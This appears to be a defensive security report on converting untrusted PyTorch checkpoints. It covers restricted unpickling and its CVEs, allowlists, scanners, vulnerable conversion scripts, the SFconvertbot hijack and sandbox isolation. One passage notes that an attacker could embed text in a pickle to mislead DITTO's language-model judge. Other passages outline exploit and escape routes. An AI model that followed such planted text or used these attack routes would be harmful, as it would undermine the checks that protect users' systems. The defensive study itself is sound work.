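The approved dictionary contains PyTorch's tensor types, storage types and number types, eleven functions that rebuild tensors or parameters, and a few standard classes such as `OrderedDict`. Ordinary tensors load as usual because the dictionary includes `_rebuild_tensor_v2`. If a pickle calls `os.system`, which is not in the dictionary, the loader raises an error instead of running the command.

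Unlike a static reader, this loader calls functions that the file selects, with arguments the file supplies. It is safe only if every approved function behaves safely with any arguments.

The restricted load is now the default, but a program can switch it off. Kellas and colleagues cite flair, a text-analysis library that does so because its own models would not load otherwise. An in-house converter can guard against this by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`. According to PyTorch's documentation, this restricts every call to `torch.load`, even when the calling code specifies an unrestricted load.

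PyTorch can also supply the metadata that a static reader would extract. Under `FakeTensorMode`, `torch.load` skips the storages and returns each tensor's data type, shape, stride and offset, along with the position of its storage in the checkpoint. A converter can then copy the bytes itself without holding a large model in memory. The loader still runs the pickle, under the usual restrictions.

The documentation lists three remaining risks. A malicious file can still make the loader crash or hang. It might also corrupt memory, although the developers try to prevent this. Finally, it can produce valid objects that cause trouble later, such as a list of indices that leads other code to write outside a tensor. A converter that only copies tensors and then exits is less exposed to this third risk than a program that uses the model.

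### Two flaws in the restricted load

Security researchers have found two serious flaws in this loader. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes CVE-2025-32434, which Ji'an Zhou discovered. This flaw let a malicious file run code even if the user had set `weights_only=True`. It affected every version up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Until the entry appeared in April 2025, many users had chosen the setting because PyTorch's documentation treated it as safe.

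The entry has no explanation of how the attack worked. It most likely used the route described in the previous section, where a TorchScript archive ran code despite a restricted load. If so, the file bypassed the approved list without exploiting a flaw in it, which is another reason to set aside any archive with a `code/` folder before loading it.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted pickle machine itself. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) gives two causes, both of them missing checks:

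- The loader applied `SETITEM` and `SETITEMS` to objects that were not dictionaries. The last row of the table above shows the gap.
- A file could declare that a storage held more or fewer numbers than the archive really contained.

Either fault could corrupt memory and might let an attacker run code without calling a forbidden function. Step 4 of pt-loader's procedure catches a storage that is too short, and a static reader has no live Python objects for `SETITEM` to damage.

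Zhou also reported this flaw. It has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation as of 30 January 2026, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). Some organizations may still have the faulty code because operating systems often supply older versions of PyTorch. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, the versions packaged in two releases of Debian Linux, as vulnerable.

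Two such flaws in under a year make a third quite plausible. The restricted load is still far safer than a full load, but a converter should use a current version of PyTorch and run it in a sandbox. *ShadowPickle* (2026) also recommends that restricted loaders check whether anything has altered their Python environment before they open a file. A converter can reduce the risk of an altered environment by starting a new process for each checkpoint.

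### Adding to the approved list

Some harmless checkpoints need functions or classes that PyTorch doesn't allow by default. `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` lists them without running the file, and a user can then approve them one at a time with `add_safe_globals`. The list may be incomplete because a pickle can create some types, such as NumPy's number types, while it loads.

The difficulty is knowing what is safe to approve. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* offers a useful test. It considers an import safe only if the imported object cannot do any of the following:

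- run code or lead to code running, in any form
- read or change the attributes or items of other objects
- import other Python objects or get hold of ones already in memory
- start another round of unpickling, even indirectly

Python's `getattr` function fails the second condition because it fetches an attribute by name. Many YOLO checkpoints call it legitimately, to retrieve one of the model's own methods. An engineer who approves `getattr` to load a YOLO model also makes it available to every other file the same process opens.

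Approval should cover individual functions, not whole modules. Gilkarov and Dubin cite an earlier study of nine restricted unpicklers, one of which approved a list of modules that let an attacker reach `eval`, the built-in Python function that runs text as code. A converter that handles only one kind of file can also use a narrower list of approved functions than PyTorch's. For example, NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* documents a loader for a single type of training data that accepts only basic Python containers, numbers and the parts needed to rebuild a tensor.

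### Blocking single calls and keeping the rest

The methods described so far stop loading a file if they find a forbidden import. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, tried to save the harmless parts of such a file. They borrowed content disarm and reconstruction, which security teams use on email attachments. This technique rebuilds every incoming file from its safe parts, whether or not the file looks suspicious.

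Despite the name, their method is a restricted load. It intercepts each `REDUCE` instruction and checks the function together with its arguments against a set of rules. If the rules forbid the call, the loader skips it and tries to continue. It then saves whatever it recovered as a new pickle or a safetensors file.

Gilkarov and Dubin tested the method on 129 ordinary PyTorch models for images, text and audio, and all of them loaded correctly. It also blocked every attack in 61 malicious files from Hugging Face, which is the "100% disarm rate" in their abstract, but it recovered an object from only 19 of them (9 of 26 plain pickles and 10 of 35 PyTorch files). Two conventional restricted unpicklers also blocked every attack but recovered nothing. When tested on two more elaborate attacks, the method blocked both and recovered an object each time.

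The 100% figure therefore measures how many attacks were stopped, not how many models were recovered. As Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge, it also depends on the user's rules, because only calls that those rules forbid are blocked. Instructions other than `REDUCE` can also run code, so a converter built this way would need similar checks on `NEWOBJ` and `BUILD`.

Most organizations would have little use for the recovered models anyway, because whoever added an attack to a checkpoint could also have changed its weights. A pipeline that finds a forbidden call in a file should normally reject the file and look for another copy of the model.

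### PickleBall: an approved list for each library

PyTorch's default list is the same for every model. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which analyzes each machine learning library's source code to produce a separate list for that library. They reason that a legitimate checkpoint should need only the classes and functions that rebuild the library's own model objects, while an attacker's file has to call something else.

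PickleBall's analysis starts with the class of the expected model and works through a queue of classes until the queue is empty. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, which specifies a function for rebuilding objects of that class, PickleBall approves importing and calling that function and adds the types of its arguments to the queue. Otherwise, it approves only importing the class itself, and adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.

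Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny library with two classes. `Model` has one attribute, `weights`, of type `Tensor`. `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method that names the function `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall first examines `Model`, approves its import and adds `Tensor` to the queue. It then examines `Tensor` and approves `read_weights_to_tensor` for import and calling. A checkpoint from this library can create a `Model` and call that one function but can't call `os.system`.

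Python code can add attributes to an object at any time, so the analysis sometimes misses a class that a harmless file needs. When a file imports an unapproved class, PickleBall replaces the class with an empty stand-in object and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Many of the missing classes hold records of how the model was trained, which a user of the model never touches. This approach suits conversion because a converter doesn't need those records either, but the converter should still check that no stand-in has replaced part of the model that contains tensors.

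The evaluation used 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. A harmless model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same output as it did after an ordinary load.

| | Harmless models loaded | Malicious files blocked |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted load | 157 of 252 (62.3%) | 84 of 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 of 252 (79.8%) | 84 of 84 |

Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 "malicious" files and found it harmless, so the real number of attacks is 83.

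Results varied sharply by library, which the averages don't show. PyTorch's restricted load handled every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four, which were flair, PyAnnote (for audio) and two generations of YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models from those four. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models but only 15 of 51 from the newer YOLO library, partly because YOLO checkpoints refer to the same class by different names. An organization that uses none of the four libraries would have gained nothing from PickleBall in this test.

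PickleBall even failed on two speech models that the restricted load accepted. It loaded both, but while the model was running, the library opened a second pickle that made a forbidden call. A converter never runs the model, so it would not have had this problem.

PickleBall adds little time. It took a median of 14 seconds to analyze a library, and it has to repeat the analysis only when the library changes. Loading took 2.62% longer on average than with Python's ordinary unpickler, although Kellas and colleagues compared it with the version written in Python, not the faster one in C. The manual work may matter more, since they had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work.

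PickleBall's main remaining weakness is that an attacker can misuse approved calls. It checks which functions a file calls, but not their order or arguments, so several harmless functions might together do something harmful. Its lists of approved imports and callable functions are also much longer than any one model needs. For each library, PickleBall approved 767 to 1,816 imports, while the models used 3 to 63. It approved 61 to 64 callable functions, of which the models used 2 to 11.

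Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that works this way on PickleBall or PyTorch's restricted load. Qin and colleagues also report that nobody has found one for PyTorch's list, though attackers have combined approved functions in other systems. A short list of functions that only rebuild tensors gives an attacker less to combine, which is a reason to try PyTorch's default list before a longer one.

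### Scanners as a first filter

A scanner examines a pickle and reports whether it looks malicious, but it doesn't extract anything. Most scanners compare the names in the file with a list. ModelScan has a list of forbidden names, Fickling has a list of approved ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both. Qin and colleagues tested all three, along with their own DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates in the table cover only the files that each scanner could read.

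| Scanner | Files read, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% |

The first column matters as much as the others. The test set included seven malicious files that PyTorch or another library would load but conventional scanners fail to unpack. All three scanners failed on all seven. A pipeline should therefore treat an unfinished scan as a warning, not a pass.

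Fickling performed very differently in Trail of Bits' own test, where it caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. The two tests probably used different allowlists. Trail of Bits had built one for machine learning from 3,000 popular files, whereas Qin and colleagues describe a default list that permits only a few basic Python types, which almost any PyTorch checkpoint would fail. The malicious files in Trail of Bits' test were also artificial, made by inserting attacks into clean files.

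Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on their own set of files, most of which is also in the larger one. It missed 9 of 84 malicious files and flagged 16 of 252 harmless ones. Five of the nine called functions that were not on ModelScan's list, and three fetched further code while loading. They also tested ModelTracer, which loads the file and monitors its effects on the operating system. It raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the 84 malicious files, mainly because it ignores files that the pickle reads or writes. Because ModelTracer has to run the pickle, it offers no protection outside a sandbox.

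False alarms are a practical problem because real attacks are rare. Qin and colleagues manually inspected the 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face's scanner had labeled "unsafe" and found no malicious behavior in any of them. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. A security team that sees many such alerts may start to ignore them.

DITTO avoids most false alarms by looking at how the file uses a function. It traces the instructions, removes the routine ones, and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether they look like an attack. Accuracy depends heavily on the model. The default, a DeepSeek model, missed no malicious files and wrongly flagged about seven files per run. GPT-4.1-nano missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that did no real damage, while Gemini-3.1-flash-lite made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the pickle to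 mislead the language model. DITTO withstood one such attempt, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

A scanner is useful at the start of a pipeline because it takes a few seconds at most and can flag files and publishers for the security team to investigate. A clean result should not change how the converter opens the file, because the scanner may have missed an attack.

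## When conversion has to run the file's own code

Most PyTorch checkpoints convert without running anything an outsider chose. The exceptions have three causes:

- The pickle calls functions or classes that are not on PyTorch's approved list.
- The model's repository includes Python files, and the converter runs them to build the model or its tokenizer.
- The conversion tool has a flaw that lets a checkpoint run code.

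A defense against one of these may do nothing about the others. For example, a restricted load limits what a pickle can call but has no effect on Python files in the repository.

### How many checkpoints a restricted load rejects

Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 pickle-only repositories in their Hugging Face survey. They used Fickling to list the callables in each file without loading it, then compared the lists with the callables PyTorch allows by default. Downloading or tracing failed for 74 repositories. Of the other 1,426 repositories, 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that a restricted load would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the last month of the survey.

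Only 36 different callables caused all the rejections, a list short enough for a security team to review by hand. A few callables from NumPy (the usual Python library for numerical arrays) and Transformers (Hugging Face's library for building and running models) caused most of the rejections. The rest came from smaller libraries such as flair, fairseq and YOLOv5.

The 15.4% probably overstates how many models have weights that a restricted load can't reach. A repository counted if any of its pickles was rejected, and Kellas and colleagues mention that some fine-tuned language models come with an extra pickle of training settings, which a converter can skip because it contains no weights. However, the survey covered only popular repositories, and less popular ones may use more custom classes.

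### The flair example

One of the rejected models is `ner-english-fast`, which finds the names of people, places and organizations in English text. It has had more than a million downloads. The documented way to load it is with flair's own loader, which switches off the restricted load. Hugging Face's scanner flags some of the file's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the file was harmless, but only after reviewing its operations by hand and reading flair's source code.

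An organization therefore shouldn't use that loader to convert such a file. HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes the same problem in flair's function for loading language models. The problem affected every version from 0.4.1 to the latest one in February 2026.

The lists of imports that Hugging Face publishes for each pickle suggest that the weights themselves don't need flair's code. Hugging Face's *ner-english-fast* shows 21 imports for the original file, including several flair classes. A newer file for a sister model, in Hugging Face's *ner-english*, has only six:

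| Import | Purpose | On PyTorch's default list? |
|---|---|---|
| `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2` | Rebuilds a tensor | Yes |
| `torch.FloatStorage` | Identifies a storage of 32-bit numbers | Yes |
| `collections.OrderedDict` | Python dictionary | Yes |
| `collections.defaultdict` | Python dictionary with default values | No |
| `builtins.int` | Python's whole-number type | No |
| `flair.data.Dictionary` | Matches labels, such as "person", with numbers | No |

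The tensors in this file use the same rebuilding function as any other PyTorch checkpoint, but the restricted load still rejected this version in the PickleBall test. Some of the imports in flair's files are left over from training. The nine imports in Hugging Face's *chunk-english-fast* include an optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training, and a scheduler, which controls how large the adjustments are.

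### Whether the tensors depend on running code

A restricted load also rejects whole-object pickles, which store the model object itself instead of its state dict. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the new default, tells users to set `weights_only=False` for these files. That is reasonable for a file the user made, but with an untrusted file it runs any code the file contains.

A static reader can often extract the weights anyway, as pt-loader does with YOLO checkpoints. Suppose someone saves the two-layer model from the first section as a whole object. The pickle creates an object of the author's own class and attaches a dictionary of attributes to it. PyTorch keeps a model's layers in an attribute called `_modules` and each layer's weights in one called `_parameters`. The first weight tensor is therefore at `_modules`, `l0`, `_parameters`, `weight`, and the reader drops the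 two attribute names to get the usual name, `l0.weight`. Its eight numbers are in a storage file, as before. The reader also has to collect any buffers from a third attribute, `_buffers`.

The PickleBall test gives some evidence that many of the rejected classes don't matter. PickleBall put empty stand-ins in place of 17 of the 34 callables that the flair models imported, yet all but one of the models worked. Kellas and colleagues then took the models from flair, PyAnnote and both YOLO libraries that had loaded with stand-ins and ran them on larger test sets. The results were the same as after an ordinary load.

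NumPy arrays need separate handling. To rebuild one, a pickle calls NumPy's `_reconstruct` function to create an empty array, then sets its shape and number type and fills it with raw bytes, which are usually stored in the pickle itself. A static reader can copy those bytes, but one that looks only for PyTorch tensors will miss them. Hugging Face's *English NER model* lists an early flair file that imports `_reconstruct` and a word-vector class from gensim, a text-analysis library. The word vectors were probably NumPy arrays, so a converter that missed them would have left out part of the trained model.

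Loading code is needed only if the file doesn't contain the weights in their final form. In the small library that Kellas and colleagues use to explain PickleBall, the pickle holds only a file name, and a function reads the weights from the named file during loading. A custom class might also store its weights in compressed form, such as the integers 10 and 20 with a scale of 0.5, and multiply them during loading to get 5 and 10. A static reader would return 10 and 20, which are wrong but look plausible.

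Even then, the converter may not have to run the pickle. An engineer can read the loading method in the library's source code and write the same multiplication into the converter. The organization then runs its own code on numbers from the file.

To find such cases, an engineer can compare the tensors that the static reader found with the names, shapes and number types that the model's source code specifies. A missing tensor, or integers where there should be floating-point numbers, suggests that the loading code creates or converts some of the tensors. Kellas and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, but it is probably rare, since NumPy and Transformers account for most of the rejections.

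### Python files in the model's repository

Some authors publish Python files with their weights because Transformers doesn't yet include their model's architecture. The library needs these files to build the model, but it doesn't run them by default. According to llama.cpp's *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run*, the user sees a message that the repository contains custom code and has to confirm before the code runs. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` skips this confirmation.

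A converter that only copies tensors doesn't need the Python files in a model's repository. Exporting a graph, for example to ONNX, may need them because the exporter requires a working model. It typically builds the model from Python code, loads the weights, passes a sample input through the model and records the operations. If the code comes from the repository, the exporter runs it both when it builds the model and when it processes the sample.

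An organization can make the export safer by extracting the weights to safetensors first, so that the export doesn't load the pickle. The export still has to run the Python files, but these are ordinary source code that an engineer can review beforehand. It should then use the exact version the engineer reviewed.

Converting to GGUF requires the model's settings and its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, but it doesn't require a working model. Hugging Face's *llama.cpp* says the conversion loads the settings and tokenizer with two Transformers classes, `AutoConfig` and `AutoTokenizer`. Both can run repository code if `trust_remote_code` is on. Parts of a converter may turn it on for particular model families, so an organization should search the version it uses for `trust_remote_code` instead of assuming that Transformers' default applies.

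Checking the converted model can also run code from the model's repository. The llama.cpp commit turned on `trust_remote_code` in a script that runs the original model, and llama.cpp's *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for embedding scripts* did the same for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. A pipeline that uses these scripts to compare the original with the converted model will run the repository's code without a confirmation prompt, even if the conversion itself didn't run it.

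Setting `trust_remote_code=False` has not always stopped a model from running its own code. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* describes a flaw that let a model's configuration make Transformers download and run Python code despite that setting, with no sign to the user. Underhill (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* that researchers at Pluto disclosed the flaw. Users need version 5.3.0 or later to avoid it. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) covers a similar flaw in version 5.2.0. When a user loaded a LightGlue model, which matches points between images, settings in the repository could override the user's refusal to run code.

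Neither description involves a pickle, so replacing the weights file with a safetensors file would not by itself stop these attacks. A converter that doesn't need a working model should read the tensors directly, without Transformers.

### Flaws in conversion scripts

The Transformers source code includes scripts that convert checkpoints made with other software. They mostly rename and rearrange tensors to match the layout Transformers uses. From 2024 to 2026, Zero Day Initiative, a program of the security company Trend that publishes software flaws, issued a series of advisories about Hugging Face's libraries, including several about these scripts.

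Many of the advisories describe unsafe unpickling, including Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers X-CLIP Checkpoint Conversion Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025). In these cases, running the conversion script on a malicious checkpoint also runs the attacker's code with the user's access rights.

Three of the scripts had a different flaw. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) concerns the script for SEW, a speech model. The script takes text supplied with the checkpoint and runs it as Python code. Zero Day Initiative found the same flaw in the scripts for SEW-D, a related model, and HuBERT, another speech model. A restricted load would not reliably prevent this, because the text is harmless data until the script runs it. The script should use a parser that accepts only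 simple values, such as numbers and lists.

In both groups, the script treats a file that may come from a stranger as safe. The reports also drew similar responses. Hugging Face rejected the SEW report, and the bug bounty program ruled the X-CLIP report out of scope. Hugging Face also confirmed that it would make no changes for a flaw in loading Megatron GPT-2 checkpoints, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers megatron_gpt2 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution* (2025).

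Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting transformers package, versions [,4.48.0)* (2024) gives the maintainers' reasons in an earlier case involving Trax models. They considered the conversion scripts accessories to the library and thought it unrealistic that an attacker would supply a malicious file for someone to convert. The installable package has left the scripts out since version 4.48.0, but they remain in the source code.

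This reasoning doesn't hold for an in-house conversion service, whose job is to convert files from strangers, though it is fair for most users of Transformers, who never run a conversion script. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-14926* rates the SEW flaw "important", partly because an attacker must first convince someone to process the checkpoint, but a conversion service may process it on request.

Hugging Face does fix some flaws of this kind. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes unsafe checkpoint loading in another of its libraries, a flaw Hugging Face fixed in version 1.0.26. The Transformers scripts are still a concern. huntr, a site where researchers report flaws in AI software, lists dozens of reports about Transformers from March to May 2026. Many concern conversion scripts, and most of those were closed as "informative"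 or "duplicate".

Some of the reported scripts call `torch.load` without setting `weights_only`, which is dangerous only with PyTorch versions before 2.6. Others explicitly set `weights_only=False`. The environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` protects against both, but not against scripts that call Python's own pickle loader, as two for MaskFormer reportedly do, or scripts that run text as code. According to a few reports, a script can also write files outside its intended folder when it unpacks an archive.

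The safest approach is to change the format before renaming the tensors. A static reader copies the tensors from the pickle to a safetensors file under their original names. An engineer then adapts the conversion script to read that file instead of opening the pickle, and checks how the script handles the model's settings.

### Choosing a method

A converter should start with the method that gives the file the least control:

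1. **Static reader.** Use the result if it contains every tensor the model needs, in the expected shape and number type.
2. **Restricted load.** Try this if the static reader doesn't support the file's layout, for example because it is an older checkpoint without a ZIP archive.
3. **Reviewed extension of the approved list.** If the restricted load rejects a few callables, an engineer reviews each one and approves only those that are safe with any arguments.
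4. **Full load in a sandbox.** Consider this only if the weights depend on loading code that the team can't reproduce, and the organization has a strong reason to use the model.
5. **Refusal.** Reject the model if the need doesn't justify a full load. Reject it at any step if the file makes a call that has no place in a model, such as one to `os.system`.

For the newer flair file, a static reader should be enough, provided it also saves the label dictionary as text. With a restricted load, an engineer would have to approve three more names. The main one to review is `flair.data.Dictionary`. PyTorch allows a file to create objects of an approved class and set their contents, so the engineer has to check what the class does during both steps. An empty stand-in class with the same name would avoid running flair's code.

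Approvals should apply to as few files as possible. For example, transformers' *Add safe_globals to resume training on PyTorch 2.6* approves some NumPy objects inside a Python context manager, which removes the approval when the block of code ends.

The converter can move from the static reader to the restricted load automatically, since neither lets the file call arbitrary functions. It should never move to a full load automatically. Stanza, a text-analysis library from Stanford, did this before version 1.12.2. Debian's *CVE-2026-54499* explains that Stanza first tried a restricted load and, if that failed with an unpickling error, opened the file without restrictions. An attacker could cause the error on purpose, so the restricted load gave no protection.

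A fallback for old software can have the same effect. Tools in ONNX Runtime, a program for running ONNX models, now try a restricted load first, but onnxruntime's *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls* notes that they return to the ordinary `torch.load` if the installed PyTorch version doesn't support it. A conversion service should instead stop with an error and let a person decide whether a full load is justified.

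A team that refuses a file can sometimes still get the model. The publisher may have a newer version with fewer imports, as flair's did, or may agree to save only the state dict.

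## Isolating the conversion step

Hugging Face's public conversion service used to run any code in a submitted checkpoint. The service ran in a sandbox, but an attacker could have done serious harm without escaping the sandbox.

An audit by Dahlgren and colleagues found the underlying flaw in March 2023, a year before anyone demonstrated an attack. The script that converts PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors files, `convert.py`, opened the checkpoints with an unrestricted load. The auditors considered the flaw easy to exploit but couldn't rate its severity, because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own site or how it protected the machine. They advised Hugging Face to warn users first, and later to switch to a restricted load or remove the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved.

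A prompt helps only people who run the script by hand, but the hosted service ran the same code behind a web page. In its March 2026 warning text, Hugging Face even recommends the hosted service to people who don't trust a file.

### The attack on the hosted converter

Anyone could submit a public repository to the service by entering its name. The service then proposed the converted file to the repository's owner from an official account, SFconvertbot.

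HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how the company's researchers added code to an image model and submitted it for conversion. They identified four things such code could do, but didn't try all of them on the live service.

| What the code could do | How far HiddenLayer tested it |
|---|---|
| Switch off the converter's size check | Worked on the live service |
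| Contact a server outside Hugging Face | Worked on the live service |
| Read SFconvertbot's access token | Not tried, but the token was in an environment variable that the code could read |
| Change how the service converts later models | Worked on a replica |

The size check stopped a conversion if the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. In a local trial, HiddenLayer's extra code pushed the model past that limit. But the converter loaded the checkpoint before it ran the check, and Python lets code in a running program replace the program's functions. So the researchers replaced the check with an unrelated function that raised no error. The live service then finished the conversion and proposed the file as usual.

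To test whether such changes would last, HiddenLayer built a simple web application on the same hosting platform and replaced one of its functions. The replacement was still active after the researchers reloaded the page. An attacker might have replaced the function that saves safetensors files on the real converter, altering every model converted afterward. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it comes from a replica of the service.

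With the token alone, an attacker could have used SFconvertbot's name to propose malicious changes to any repository. The account had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft were among the owners who had accepted its proposals. HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing its results on 21 February 2024, but couldn't rule out that someone had already used the flaw.

Hugging Face has since changed the script to use PyTorch's restricted loader. But in the March 2026 version, one process still downloads the checkpoint, opens it, compares the result with the original and publishes the result. That process also holds the access token, so another flaw in the restricted loader could expose the token again.

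In-house converters may inherit this design. In the Hugging Face forum discussion *.bin to safetensors without publishing it on hub?*, someone asks how to convert a file locally and is advised to look at the service's script. In July 2024, an older copy of that script on Hugging Face's site still omitted the `weights_only` setting, so it is unsafe with PyTorch versions before 2.6.

In the discussion, the person who asked also found that they could simplify the process by calling the script's `convert_file` function directly. This function reads one local file and writes another, without a token or internet access.

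### What a sandbox has to guarantee

A team that needs a full load can run it in a disposable sandbox to limit the damage the file's code can do. This is safe only if the code can't escape, the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing, and the output is harmless.

In the Hugging Face case, HiddenLayer's researchers didn't break out of the container, and they thought most of the risk fell on the site's repositories and their users. A stronger container would have made no difference, because the token was inside the container and the service published whatever the container produced.

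A converter needs protection on all three points. These measures provide it:

| Measure | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| A microVM or gVisor instead of a plain container | Escape through a flaw in the host's kernel |
| No network | Stolen data leaving the machine, and attacks on other machines or the host's network code |
| No GPU | Escape through GPU drivers and tools |
| No credentials | Theft of tokens and keys |
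| A fresh machine for each model | Changes to later conversions |
| Read-only input | Changes to the original before someone checks the result |
| One output with a size limit | Unexpected files and full disks |
| Separate processes for fetching and publishing | Direct access to the public site or the internal registry |

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the code inside can reach. The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and isolates programs from one another. Programs request its services through system calls.

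- **A container** is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the computer. Its system calls go straight to the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw may be enough for an escape.
- **gVisor**, from Google, puts another program, the Sentry, between the code and the host. The Sentry acts as a kernel for the code and makes a smaller range of system calls to the real one.
- **A microVM** is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A program on the host, such as Amazon's Firecracker, starts it and supplies simulated disks and network devices. To escape, the code has to exploit that program or the parts of the host's kernel that support it.

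In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products on one Linux server, each with its default settings. They assumed an operator who runs untrusted code on its own infrastructure, as an in-house converter does.

| Product | Type | Kernel that the code sees | Kinds of system call made to the host | System calls that the filter allows | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 |
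|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | The host's | 62 | No filter found | 11 |
| gVisor | gVisor | An imitation | 41 | 84 | 5 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | Its own | 13 | 55 | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | Its own | 25 | No filter found | 11 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | Its own | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 12 |

The fourth column comes from a test that started Python and loaded two data libraries, much as a conversion job would. The last column counts features that attackers have used to take over a Linux kernel or escape a container. The high counts for two of the microVMs are less alarming than Daytona's because these features mostly belong to the guest's kernel. An attacker who exploited one would normally still be inside the virtual machine, while the same attack on Daytona would hit the host.

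MicroVM products also differ from one another, so a team should check a product's settings and engine version as well as its type. E2B applies a strict filter to every Firecracker thread, while microsandbox applies none. Arrakis lets code in the guest use the interface for starting further virtual machines, which a converter never needs. Some products also update slowly. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked in May 2026, E2B's default Firecracker version for self-hosting hadn't changed for 399 days.

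The study deliberately gives no overall ranking. For conversion, a Firecracker microVM seems the best default because it has a separate kernel and makes few kinds of system call to the host. gVisor is a good alternative on machines that can't run virtual machines. It left the fewest risky features reachable, and its developers continuously test it in public with random inputs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no such testing for any of the microVM engines.

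### Two kernel flaws from 2026

Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux since 2017 that researchers disclosed in April 2026, illustrates the weakness of containers. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) explains that it let an ordinary user write four bytes of their choice into the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of files in memory. Docker, whose software runs containers, points out that the entire system shares this cache. Code in a container could therefore change what other programs read from a file, and use that to gain administrator rights.

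Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that a working exploit was already circulating. Docker's developers tried to protect users whose kernels were still vulnerable, but their first attempt broke 32-bit programs.

In *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, E2B's head of engineering, Srnka, says the flaw did not affect the company's microVMs. Srnka has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the design, since code in a microVM reaches only its own kernel's page cache.

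MicroVMs have also failed. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw that Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found during a challenge run by Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. Yibelo sent specially made network packets from inside a microVM, and each could carry back about 32 bytes of the host's memory. The flaw was in the host kernel's network code, not in Firecracker.

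Yibelo demonstrated the memory leak on Vercel's live service. On his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, he also crashed the host with two packets and took control of it. Nobody has reported a real attack. The kernel's developers have released a fix, but its author describes it as one layer of defense and says a fuller check is still missing.

Researchers found both flaws with the help of AI. Yibelo's team used GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning tool. More such discoveries seem likely, so a converter's design should limit the damage if the code escapes. The conversion host should hold no valuable data or credentials, and the processes that fetch and publish models should run on other hosts. Otherwise, a leak like PwnEscape could expose their tokens in the host's memory.

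### Removing the network and the GPU

A microVM without a network device could not have sent Yibelo's packets, and code running inside it can't send out anything it finds. In its announcement of the challenge, Vercel warned that code doesn't need to break out of a virtual machine if it can use one network path that the designers overlooked. On a cloud machine, for example, any program can often get temporary credentials by requesting them from an internal address.

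Starting the machine without a network device is simpler and safer than relying on firewall rules, which someone may get wrong. The converter then can't download missing Python packages, so the team has to preinstall a fixed version of each library in the machine's disk image.

A converter doesn't need a GPU. It copies numbers without running the model, and Hugging Face's script loads every tensor into ordinary memory. Connecting a GPU exposes a large driver that runs with high privileges, and containers need additional tools to use the GPU.

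One of these tools, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, has had several serious flaws. *NVIDIAScape*, published in July 2025 by the cloud security company Wiz, describes one that let a malicious container image take full control of the host. A malicious checkpoint couldn't have used this flaw directly, because the organization builds the converter's image itself. But Wiz had disclosed a similar escape the year before, and another flaw followed in July 2026.

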